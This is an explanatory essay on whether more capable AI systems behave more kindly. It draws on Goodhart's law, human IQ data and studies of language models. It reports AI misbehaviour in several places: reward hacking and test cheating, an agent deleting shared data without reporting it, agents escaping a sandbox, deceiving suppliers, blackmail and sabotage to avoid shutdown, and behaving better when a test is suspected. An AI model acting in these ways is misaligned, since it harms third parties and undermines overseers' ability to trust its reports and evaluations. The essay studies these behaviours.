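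Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several versions of Goodhart's law. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracks the goal in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. They describe two ways this can happen. The fitted formula may be too simple, such as a straight line through data that follow a curve that turns down. Or the formula may be right for the observed range, but other causes take over beyond it, as they do with the wind.

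*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts extremal Goodhart with regressional Goodhart, in which the goal rises with the proxy, but by less. An example would be a mind 30 SDs above average in intelligence but only 3 SDs above average in kindness. Anyone who knows the correlation can allow for that gap in advance. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply as a system is scaled up.

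It isn't inevitable, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyse a simple model:

proxy = goal + discrepancy

They first assume that the goal and the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal both follow bell curves, with the goal varying more. As selection for high proxy values gets stricter, the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group shrinks to zero, but the average value of the goal keeps rising. They call this case benign. The same would happen if the relationship between intelligence and kindness stayed linear at every level of intelligence.

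A proxy becomes unreliable at extreme values when its discrepancy from the goal has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous discrepancies are much more common than on a bell curve. Wealth has this kind of tail, unlike height. An extreme proxy value then almost always comes from an extreme discrepancy and reveals little about the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting for the proxy becomes useless and then harmful as the tail gets heavier relative to the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that proxy and goal can be negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

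In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the expected goal falls in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *m* is the lowest proxy value accepted and *b* describes the tail. With *b* = 3, doubling *m* cuts the expected goal to a quarter. But they chose an example in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. Without a link like this, the goal may stop improving rather than fall.

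Human intelligence roughly follows a bell curve because differences in it come from many small influences. A single influence can matter much more in machines, because a company can multiply a system's computing power by a thousand. If computing power has no connection with kindness, it is part of the discrepancy and gives it a very heavy tail. Extreme intelligence in a machine would then mainly be evidence that its developer had a large budget for chips, and hardly any evidence that the machine is kind.

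### Thompson's argument from gifted children

Thompson extends the link between intelligence and goodness to both exceptionally gifted children and AI. He holds that these children are unusually compassionate, and that the same link is now appearing in AI. His evidence about children includes Terman's results, the psychologist Leta Hollingworth's accounts of truthful and morally courageous children, and Miraca Gross's finding that some of the most gifted did extremely well on the Defining Issues Test. In 2023, Microsoft researchers gave that test to several language models. Thompson sets the scores side by side, along with IQs that are partly his own rough estimates.

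| Who took the test | IQ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 155 | 55.68 |
| Gifted child | 170 | 50 |
| Gifted child | 163 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 | 47.41 |
| Average university student | 115 | 44.1 |
| GPT-3 | 115 | 29.84 |
| Average high-school student | 100 | 28.7 |

Tirri warns that these scores measure reasoning and don't predict conduct. Even if they did measure kindness, people and machines would not be on the same line. GPT-3 and the average university student have the same estimated IQ, but their scores differ by 14 points. Among the humans, scores rise by about 15 points over the 15 IQ points between high school and university students, but by only 6 over the next 55 IQ points, up to the gifted children. That looks more like a curve that levels off than a straight line. The comparison is unfair to the gifted children, who were younger than the university students, but it doesn't support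 extending a straight line to superintelligence.

Thompson also discusses an exception, Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician with an IQ of 167 who killed three people with homemade bombs. Thompson blames trauma, particularly a week Kaczynski spent isolated in hospital at nine months old. He argues that language models don't suffer as humans do, so they will probably keep their innate kindness. But if a bad week in infancy can outweigh an IQ of 167, then kindness depends heavily on how people are treated as young children. Machines avoid that kind of harm but also miss the good treatment most children get. Thompson is right that there is no precedent for an amoral superintelligence, but there is none for a kind one either.

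His more promising point is that language models learn from an immense amount of human writing, much as children absorb values along with language. This training might do some of what a human upbringing does, so part of the human pattern might also hold in machines. This claim is about a mechanism, and unlike the claim about gifted children, it can be tested on existing AI systems.

### Does refusing to extrapolate help the pessimist?

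An optimist could accept all of these objections and reply that they count equally against predictions of cruelty. On this view, human data can't show whether a superintelligence would be kind or cruel, and they support a curve that turns down beyond the measured range no better than a straight line.

The limits on extrapolation also rule out some popular pessimistic arguments. The slightly negative correlations between intelligence and altruism on one questionnaire are no reason to expect a malicious superintelligence. The way humans treat chickens isn't proof of how a superintelligence would treat humans, because that too is an extrapolation to another kind of mind, which may have no appetite for meat or anything like it. A pessimist who wants to predict cruelty needs an argument about causes, such as what a particular training method rewards.

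But the reply doesn't show that greater intelligence would itself make AI safer, as the optimist first concluded. Without the trend to rely on, a superintelligence might be kind, hostile or indifferent, and an indifferent one could cause great suffering while pursuing something else. A company that can't tell which curve its next system will follow has more reason to examine that system's values before giving it power.

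## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

AI systems differ widely in capability, so researchers can check whether the more capable ones behave better. Most of the systems they test are language models, which learn from human writing and then get further training from their developers. Many can also work as agents, using a computer to carry out tasks by themselves.

Researchers can record what a model does, such as whether it shares points with a stranger, cheats on a task or lies to a supplier, but no test yet shows whether it cares about anyone. On the behavioral evidence, how well a model behaves depends at least as much on how its developer trained it as on how capable it is.

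### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it better at mathematics, logic and planning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning also makes models less cooperative. They compared models from four companies with and without reasoning, and ran each game 100 times per model. Three of the games were the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and in each a player started with 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep the points or give them to the other player, who then received 200. In the public goods game, each of four players put all or none of their points into a pot, which the experimenters doubled.

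In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model without reasoning and the second for its reasoning counterpart.

| Models | Share given away (dictator game) | Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | Cooperated (public goods game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
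| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Every reasoning version gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the drop ranged from almost total for Google's models to slight for Claude. DeepSeek's V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off in one model. For each of the other three companies, they compared two separate models and assumed that the two had similar training.

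They also made GPT-4o itself reason by telling it to work through a set number of steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. In one trial, though, the last step GPT-4o wrote for itself was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". It seems to have treated the game as a puzzle about earning the most points, which is a natural reading of the instructions. The points are worth nothing to a model, and no real partner loses anything when it keeps them.

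The reasoning models' choices in the dictator game suggest that they weren't simply selfish. A selfish player gives nothing, but o1 gave away 42 points on average and R1 gave 28. People give about 28% in such games, according to a meta-analysis by Engel (2011).

High cooperation without reasoning may not be a sign of kindness either, since some of it may be closer to a verbal habit. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for both players whatever the other does. Models without reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, although neither a kind player nor a selfish one has a reason to refuse. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 without reasoning cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, no matter how much of the history it could see. Other models without reasoning stopped cooperating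 in some runs and not in others, apparently at random.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group can gain at most 4,000. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. When Proto and colleagues sorted students by test score, the higher-scoring groups cooperated more and earned more. But those students knew that there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, while the models read only that "future interactions are uncertain". It is also harder to punish one free-rider in a group of four than a single partner. So o1 had less reason than the students to expect to gain from cooperating.

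Newer models don't all behave like o1. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models from seven companies play 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with identical instructions, the least cooperative model cooperated 1.5% of the time and the most cooperative 71.5%. Some models always defected, some cooperated to the end, and some cooperated until the last round, then defected when their partner could no longer retaliate. In competitive games, the models had become more alike. We would expect both results if capability determines how well a model finds the winning move but not whether it plays to win at its partner's expense.

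### Cheating on tasks

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score without doing the job properly. An early result suggested that more capable models do this more often. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier, less capable o1-preview tried to hack it in 36%.

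That pattern has not held across a wider range of models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks with rules about what they may attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did so no more or less often than others. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

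The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from the same test that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
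| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, and Opus 5.5 cheats less than its predecessor, Opus 5. This seems to support the view that more capable models behave better, but the margins of error are wide. The cheating rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the top few models may be due to chance.

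The gaps between companies are much larger, even when their models are about equally capable. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model had $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it could from a vending machine. Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, yet Grok cheated about 12 times as often in Gray Swan's test. Running a vending machine is only one kind of ability, and each average comes from six runs, but a modest difference in capability could hardly explain such a large difference in cheating.

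The ranking also depends on the test. Gray Swan measured how easily outsiders can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best on this test.

### Why cheating is not the same as unkindness

A model that looks up the answers to a test misleads the examiner, but it may harm nobody else. Similarly, a person may cheat on a pointless exam and be very good to their friends. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying any intent to deceive, and the models often described what they had done as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

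Other cheats do harm people. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Both cases look more like indifference than a wish to hurt anyone, but indifference is enough for cruelty when somebody suffers as a result.

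The vending-machine test comes closer to measuring how models treat others. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. Opus made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The suppliers were simulated and the instruction was to make money, so the models may have treated the test as a game in which bluffing was fair. Still, Opus 5.5 lied to third parties when lying was profitable, even though it rarely cheats on the tasks people give it, so an agent may satisfy the company using it while mistreating that company's suppliers.

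### Do safety scores rise with capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues directly compared the capability and safety scores of dozens of models. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) correlated highly with general capability, and also correlated with the amount of computation used to train the model.

That could mean that capable models are safer. Ren and colleagues were more worried that many of the benchmarks were actually measuring capability, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. For example, a model that understands language better will score higher on a test of identifying which of two actions is wrong, whether or not it would avoid the wrong action itself. Tests of moral reasoning in people have the same problem. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research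 should pursue goals that can be separated from general capability in the data.

AISI's result fits this explanation. AISI recorded what models did instead of asking them questions, and found no correlation between their behavior and their capability. The two studies used different models and very different tests, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Capability or training?

Even a strong correlation between capability and good conduct would be hard to interpret, because developers deliberately train their models to behave well, and they may put the most work into their most capable ones. Write this as two equations, with everything in standard deviations and the other influences unrelated:

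- conduct = *a* × capability + *b* × safety training + other influences
- safety training = *c* × capability + other influences

Someone who compares models without measuring their safety training will then find that

observed slope = *a* + *b* × *c*

Any positive slope between capability and good conduct could arise because more capable models get more safety training, even if capability by itself makes conduct worse. As an invented example, suppose that capability by itself makes conduct slightly worse (*a* = −0.1), that safety training improves it (*b* = 0.5), and that more capable models get more of this training (*c* = 0.6). The observed slope is *a* + *bc* = −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so more capable models behave better. If developers stopped giving more capable models more safety training, *c* would fall to 0 and the slope would become −0.1. To find out what training contributes, researchers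 need to change the training and keep the rest of the model the same.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training. They then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in fictional dilemmas where doing so could help it pursue its goal or avoid being shut down.

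| Further training | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The last set contained only about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far too few to change general ability much. So misconduct fell by a factor of about 20 while capability stayed nearly the same.

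Other comparisons between Claude models also show that more capable models don't always behave better. Opus 4, the larger model of its generation, was more prone to this misconduct than Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary of the research, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, has done so.

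A perfect score may not show that a model behaves well in general, though, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas much like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training did not improve behavior on separate tests, and that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The training on advice carried over better to other situations, perhaps because the models learned the reasons as well as the answers.

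Greater capability may make good conduct easier to achieve, because a more capable model can help make better training material. Claude wrote the advice examples, then revised them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the final revision, misconduct was 19% instead of 1%. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models to need fewer steps. However, people decided what the training material should teach.

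Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Social Priors* (2026), the open model OLMo decided how much money to send to a stranger in a trust game. It originally sent $2.30, then $3.40 after prosocial training or $1.10 after antisocial training. But in the study's main experiments, both kinds of training made models send more to strangers than the original model did, so developers can't assume that training will have the effect they intended.

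In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as the earlier, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also credits this improvement to training, with changes ranging from the text the model first learned from to how graders scored its later work.

### The same model in different company

A model's behaviour can also change when its capability and training stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of these agents still cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating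 neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Instructions also affect how models behave. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut this to 8.5%, but it made four models cheat more.

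These differences are as large as most of those between models in Gray Swan's test. A cheating rate measured in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in others.

### When a model suspects a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, good test results reveal little about what it will do at other times. OpenAI lists this as a limit on its results for GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found that the model falsified data much less often than Sol but recognised much more often that it was in a test.

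A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or ruthless. A trustworthy model never misbehaves. A ruthless one misbehaves in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real situations, and never when it suspects a test. The model passes 20 tests in a row.

- If it never suspects a test, a ruthless model would pass all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01. The chance that the model is trustworthy rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99%.
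- If it suspects 90% of tests, a ruthless model misbehaves in only 2% of them and passes all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. The chance that the model is trustworthy rises only to 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%.

In the second case, reaching 99% would take about 220 clean tests. If the model suspected every test, no number of clean tests would be enough.

This also distorts comparisons between models. If more capable models are better at spotting tests than less capable ones, they will look better behaved even when both behave the same in real use. Researchers can't fully correct for this by reading a model's reasoning, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked afterwards.

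Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better, however. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude sometimes read their dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction tend to. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Some tests may therefore make a model look worse than it would be in a real office, and others may make it look better. Evaluators can reduce both errors by making tests harder to tell from ordinary work and by checking the results against how models behave in actual use.

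## Does intelligence guarantee kindness, or only make it more likely?

Developers can't test an AI system in every situation it will meet, and a system that detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. So it would be very useful to know that a sufficiently intelligent mind has to be kind. Some writers have argued for something close to that, while others think intelligence at most makes kindness more likely. The two groups often misunderstand each other because several different claims sound alike.

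### Four claims

- The guarantee: every highly intelligent mind is kind.
- The majority claim: most highly intelligent minds are kind.
- The tendency: a more intelligent mind is more likely to be kind.
- The possibility claim: a mind could be both highly intelligent and cruel.

Suppose for simplicity that every mind is either kind or cruel. Each row of the table covers all the minds that could exist in one imaginary world.

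| Kind among average minds | Kind among highly intelligent minds | Guarantee | Majority | Tendency | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | True | True | False | False |
| 80% | 80% | False | True | False | True |
| 60% | 90% | False | True | True | True |
| 1% | 5% | False | False | True | True |
| 95% | 60% | False | True | False | True |

The guarantee implies the majority claim and rules out the possibility claim. It doesn't imply the tendency, because the guarantee would also hold if all minds were kind at every level of intelligence, and then greater intelligence wouldn't make kindness more likely. None of the other claims implies another on the list.

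The bomber Ted Kaczynski shows that great intelligence by human standards doesn't guarantee kindness. He is no evidence against a tendency for more intelligent minds to be kinder, just as one heavy smoker who lives to 95 doesn't show that smoking is harmless. To refute the claim that most highly intelligent minds are kind, researchers would need a fair count of such minds, and to refute the tendency they would need to compare minds at different levels of intelligence.

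Someone who believes that intelligence guarantees kindness can also reply that no human is intelligent enough for the guarantee to apply. Human cases could then neither refute nor support the claim, so it would need an argument that doesn't rely on them.

The possibility of a cruel superintelligence doesn't make one almost certain, though some people make the opposite mistake of inferring that it does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes a version of this argument, in which humans could live with only a tiny part of all possible goals, so a new mind's goals will almost surely fall outside that part. That would follow if the goals were picked at random, but developers try to choose them.

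### The argument from moral truth

The main argument for a guarantee has four premises:

1. Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind will find out which things those are.
3. Any mind that knows what is right will do it.
4. Doing what is right includes being kind to people.

If all four premises are true, every sufficiently intelligent mind will treat people kindly. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination of moral truth, discovery and motivation the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute every part of it. People often leave the premise about kindness unstated.

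*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral values and a future AI is a moral agent, it will adopt those values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also holds that moral rules differ from physical laws because agents are free to break them, and that praise and blame would otherwise make no sense. If so, moral truth could give a superintelligence a reason to behave well but couldn't guarantee that it would.

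### Are there moral truths, and would intelligence find them?

Moral realism is the view that there are such truths. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted it or leaned towards it, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suggest that if there is no moral truth, and so no goal is better than any other, someone who warns about human extinction can only mean that it is bad by their own ethics, and has no argument to offer a person whose ethics favour it. Häggström, who doubts moral realism, replies that he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He also mentions the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a realist but is as sure as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies. So people can reject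 moral realism and keep their values, but they lose a reason to expect that a machine with quite different values would arrive at theirs.

If moral truths resemble mathematical ones, as *Against Coercion* suggests they might, very different minds could discover the same moral truths, just as any mind good enough at mathematics can prove that there is no largest prime number. Müller and Cannon add that a superintelligence would, by definition, far surpass humans in almost every domain of interest, including ethics. Dung grants that it might write better ethics papers than anyone alive.

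Bostrom is less sure that intelligence in his sense would be enough. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be a brilliant planner. Fully grasping moral truths may take some ability that planning doesn't require.

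A realist can reply that anyone clever enough will drop the preference after noticing that pain hurts just as much on Tuesdays. But the man never denied this. To change, he would have to care that he was treating similar pains differently. Similarly, a mind might see that a stranger's pain is just like its own and still not care about the stranger's pain.

Häggström adds that intelligence helps a mind reject falsehoods. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If there are no objective moral truths, greater intelligence should likewise make a mind less likely to believe in them. So even if intelligent minds tend to discover moral truths, that doesn't reduce the doubt about whether any exist.

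### Does knowing what is right make a mind do it?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Believing that there is water in a glass makes you reach for it only if you are thirsty. If Hume was right, a mind could believe that killing is wrong and carry on killing, unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. Immanuel Kant disagreed. In Müller and Cannon's summary, he held that greater rationality brings both better insight into morality and a stronger motive to follow it.

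The argument that intelligence guarantees kindness fails if Hume was right, and Bostrom gives three reasons it may fail even if Hume was wrong. A mind may have other desires strong enough to override any motive its moral beliefs supply. A mind may also be highly intelligent without having those motivating beliefs. Or a machine may be very good at steering the world towards some goal while having nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

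Moral internalism is the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the person who makes them. Dung tests it with the example of an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice about right and wrong but feels no motivation to follow it. Most internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because the professor uses words like "ought" only to report what other people call right.

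Dung points out that even if internalism is true, a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

The argument for a guarantee therefore uses "know" in two ways. If knowing what is right means reliably giving the right answers, intelligence may well bring that knowledge, but a person who has it needn't be moved to act on it. Motivation follows by definition if knowing includes being moved to act, but then we no longer have a reason to think that intelligence brings this kind of knowledge.

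Many internalists hold a weaker view: moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Others hold that moral judgments always provide some motivation, but that stronger motives can outweigh it.

In the same survey, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% favoured its denial. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would favour both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller still. The share of specialists who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true, and Kant may have been right. But the guarantee holds only if both views are true, and only a minority of specialists seem to hold both.

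### Would moral truth be good for people?

If a superintelligence discovered the true morality and followed it, we might still dislike the result, depending on what that morality requires. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If that view were true, the superintelligence would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are surely not the best arrangement, so it would kill us to make room.

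Bostrom suggested a compromise for people choosing the values of such a mind. They could let it convert almost the whole accessible universe, except for a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. But if all sufficiently intelligent minds act on the moral truth, its builders don't have that choice.

Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though it might come about without harming anyone. Dung says that if extinction were best, we probably ought not to resist it. Perhaps so, but people who hope a superintelligence will be kind want it to care about us for our own sake. A mind that spared us only because a correct ethical theory required it would not care about us in that way, and our safety would depend on the details of the theory.

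### Judging a new goal by the old one

Müller and Cannon have another objection to the idea of a ruthless superintelligence, one that doesn't start from moral truth. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI able to escape human control would have to think like the general.

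One thought experiment involves a vastly improved Go program that is clever enough to see that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. The question is why such a program would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a mind could have the thought and not act on it. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, another supplement to their book, they describe an AI whose single overriding goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. Suppose it considers caring about friendship and justice instead. It expects to make a million cubes if it keeps its present goal and a thousand if it switches. Its only standard for comparing the two futures is the number of cubes, so it keeps its goal. More intelligence would make its forecasts more accurate but wouldn't change that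 standard.

Dung gives the more familiar example of a football fan who only wants their team to win. The fan has a reason not to start supporting the other side, because they might then stop helping their team. So even if a superintelligence would be able to revise its goals, as Müller and Cannon argue, it might not want to, and the new goals might not be kinder.

An agent can still have reasons to change its final goals. Bostrom notes that it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals, or it might already have the goal of becoming compassionate. Häggström imagines a paperclip-maker captured by a stronger AI devoted to preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip-maker rewrites its own goal to care about ecosystems, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it can find otherwise.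 The paperclip-maker agrees because that leaves more paperclips. Its final goal really does change, but because of the stronger AI's bargaining power, which a crueller AI could have used to demand a crueller goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-making AI couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is the better goal. Häggström replied that an AI that switched for that reason had never been a pure paperclip-maker, because its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. Someone who thinks moral truth would change any sufficiently intelligent mind rejects that assumption.

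So the argument works for a mind that has one fixed goal and uses it to make every choice, including whether to keep that goal. We still have to ask whether powerful AI systems will be like that.

### Minds without one fixed goal

Aaronson doubts that an AI would have a single, fixed goal. He notes that one could describe ChatGPT's goal as being friendly and helpful, predicting the next piece of text, both, or neither. Future systems might also have partial or changing goals. He thinks that if one of those goals were the pursuit of wisdom, it would rule out killing people to make paperclips.

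People don't work like the cube-maker. Some who were indifferent to slavery came to think it mattered a great deal. Bostrom mentions people who don't much like children but decide to have one because they expect to love it once it arrives. Dung offers two replies to such examples. Our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't change. Or humans may differ from machines here, because engineers can often train the same kind of system to pursue almost any score they specify. Some game-playing programs, for instance, have learned to go round in circles endlessly because that collected the most points.

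The reply about drives doesn't fit the people who changed their minds about slavery very well. The reply about training is stronger, but Dung leaves open whether it applies to a mind able to handle the whole range of real-world tasks. Engineers can train a program to do well at one game with almost any scoring rule, but nobody has shown that they could produce such a mind with an equally wide choice of rules.

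Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human values change in messy ways. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they write that people don't cleanly separate what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means. For example, someone who drives to the supermarket to buy food may grow fond of the drive. But they think messy goals make a mind harder to predict, not kinder, and that when such a mind reflects, it will still use its present preferences to decide which parts of itself to keep.

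Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as an example. Humans value it for its own sake, but an AI might see its own curiosity as a crude rule of thumb and replace it with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they conclude that reflection could push an AI further from a future humans would want. An AI might discard kindness in the same way. Reflection could also strengthen kindness, if a mind with mixed motives approved of its kindness and disapproved of its other motives. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that unlikely because they expect an AI's first preferences to be alien. That expectation is about the results of AI training, and reasoning about reflection alone can't show whether it is right.

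Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, describes a middle position between a single destination for all minds and complete freedom. A mind's goals may drift as it reflects and come to rest at one of several end points, depending on where they began. As an invented example, let *k* be the share of a mind's concern that goes to the welfare of others, and let each round of reflection change it by

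*k* × (1 − *k*) × (*k* − 0.3)

A mind that starts at 0.4 gains a little with each round of reflection and ends up close to 1, while one that starts at 0.2 loses a little each time and ends up close to 0. Reflection therefore widens a small initial difference. It makes kindness more common if most minds start above 0.3 and rarer if most start below, but it doesn't guarantee kindness in either case.

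*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the idea that any goal can be combined with any intelligence. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve organisms' needs, so evolved intelligence always comes with values, and it therefore considers the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Animal intelligence may always come with values, but what an animal needs to flourish includes food, safety and, in some species, killing a rival's young. The paper's argument links intelligence to having some values, and a link to kindness would need a separate argument.

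### Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis"

Aaronson doesn't claim that intelligence guarantees kindness. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that extent. Instead of the Orthogonality Thesis, whose name refers to right angles, he says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

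Aaronson names no angle, but a correlation can be expressed as one. If you subtract the average from people's scores on each of two traits and treat each set of scores as an arrow, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A correlation of 0 is a right angle, 0.1 is about 84 degrees, and 0.19, the Swedish figure for charitable giving, is about 79 degrees. So the human evidence, where it shows a positive correlation, fits Aaronson's name for his thesis fairly well.

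His main reason is education, which he thinks has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. (He also appeals to the Second World War, a much weaker case.) He argues that anyone who believes knowledge makes people better can't also believe that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice.

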